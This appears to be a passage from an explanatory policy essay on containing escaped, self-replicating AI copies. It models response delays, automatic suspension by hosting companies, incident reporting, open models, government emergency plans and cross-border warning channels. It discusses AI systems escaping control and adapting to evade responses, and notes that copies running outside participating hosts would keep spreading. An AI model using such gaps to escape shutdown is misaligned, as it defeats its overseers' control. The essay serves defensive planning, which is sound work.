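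### What would shorten the delay

The response delay is the sum of several steps. Suppose defenders need 24 hours to notice the copies, 12 to confirm what they are, 12 to decide what to do and 24 to get the first hosting companies to act. The delay is then three days, and the chance of containing the three daily copies is 40%. If the companies had agreed in advance to act on a developer's warning, without waiting for confirmation or a decision from anyone else, the delay would be two days and the chance 51%.

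Cooperation from hosting companies can help a second time, because somebody has to shut down each new copy too. Suppose the average copy in the example lasts 26.7 hours after the response begins, and a company spends six of those hours considering the request to shut it down. Automatic suspension would cut the total to 20.7 hours, which would lower Rc to 0.86 and make the copies certain to die out. But it works only on participating companies' machines. If more than about 12% of copies ran elsewhere and carried on undisturbed, Rc would be above 1 again.

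Automatic suspension would also interrupt legitimate customers. If a company's customers moved 10,000 large models a day for ordinary reasons and its detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would suspend 100 legitimate jobs a day. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" that are quick to reset, like the halts that stop trading when share prices fall too far. Quick resets would shorten the interruptions from false alarms, but the company would have to check each flagged job first, or an escaped copy would resume running. The paper reserves such measures mainly for accidents. It recommends a series of deliberate, authorised steps against a system that adapts to the response, which would be harder to evade but slower.

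Developers also have to report an escape. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting, protect employees who raise concerns, and keep better track of computing resources. They also argue that developers should have clear rules for passing warnings upwards and should practise using them. A reporting rule would have to match the speed of the copies. If it gave a developer two weeks, authorities would hear about the weekly copies just as the chance of containment fell to one-half, and about the daily ones long after containment had come to depend almost entirely on luck. Reporting also can't shorten the time a developer takes to notice a problem, which was by far the longest part of the delay in Anthropic's break-ins.

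Open models have no single developer who could notice that copies had escaped. Somani and colleagues point out that people can run and modify open models with little oversight. Hosting companies, internet providers and the owners of hacked machines would have to detect the copies instead, and each would see only a few.

Governments have begun to treat loss of control over AI as something to plan for. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the risk appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Including the risk in these documents doesn't by itself speed up a response. The delay depends on whether a named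 official can order a shutdown at night or on a weekend, and whether the companies that receive the order know how to carry it out.

Officials may also hesitate because they don't know who is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack, because that would shape the international response. Such caution is understandable when another country might be responsible. But a hosting company doesn't need to know who released a copy before suspending it, so a plan could let the first shutdowns go ahead while the investigation continues.

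Copies could cross borders within minutes, and no country can order a shutdown in another. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) was an early call for ways to communicate AI emergencies quickly between countries, and in September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel would shorten the delay only if warnings reached people who could get machines shut down and those people believed them. Each government might suspect that the other's warning was an excuse to look inside its data centres. The two countries would do better to agree beforehand on what evidence a warning should contain, because settling that during an outbreak could easily take longer than the two days in the example.
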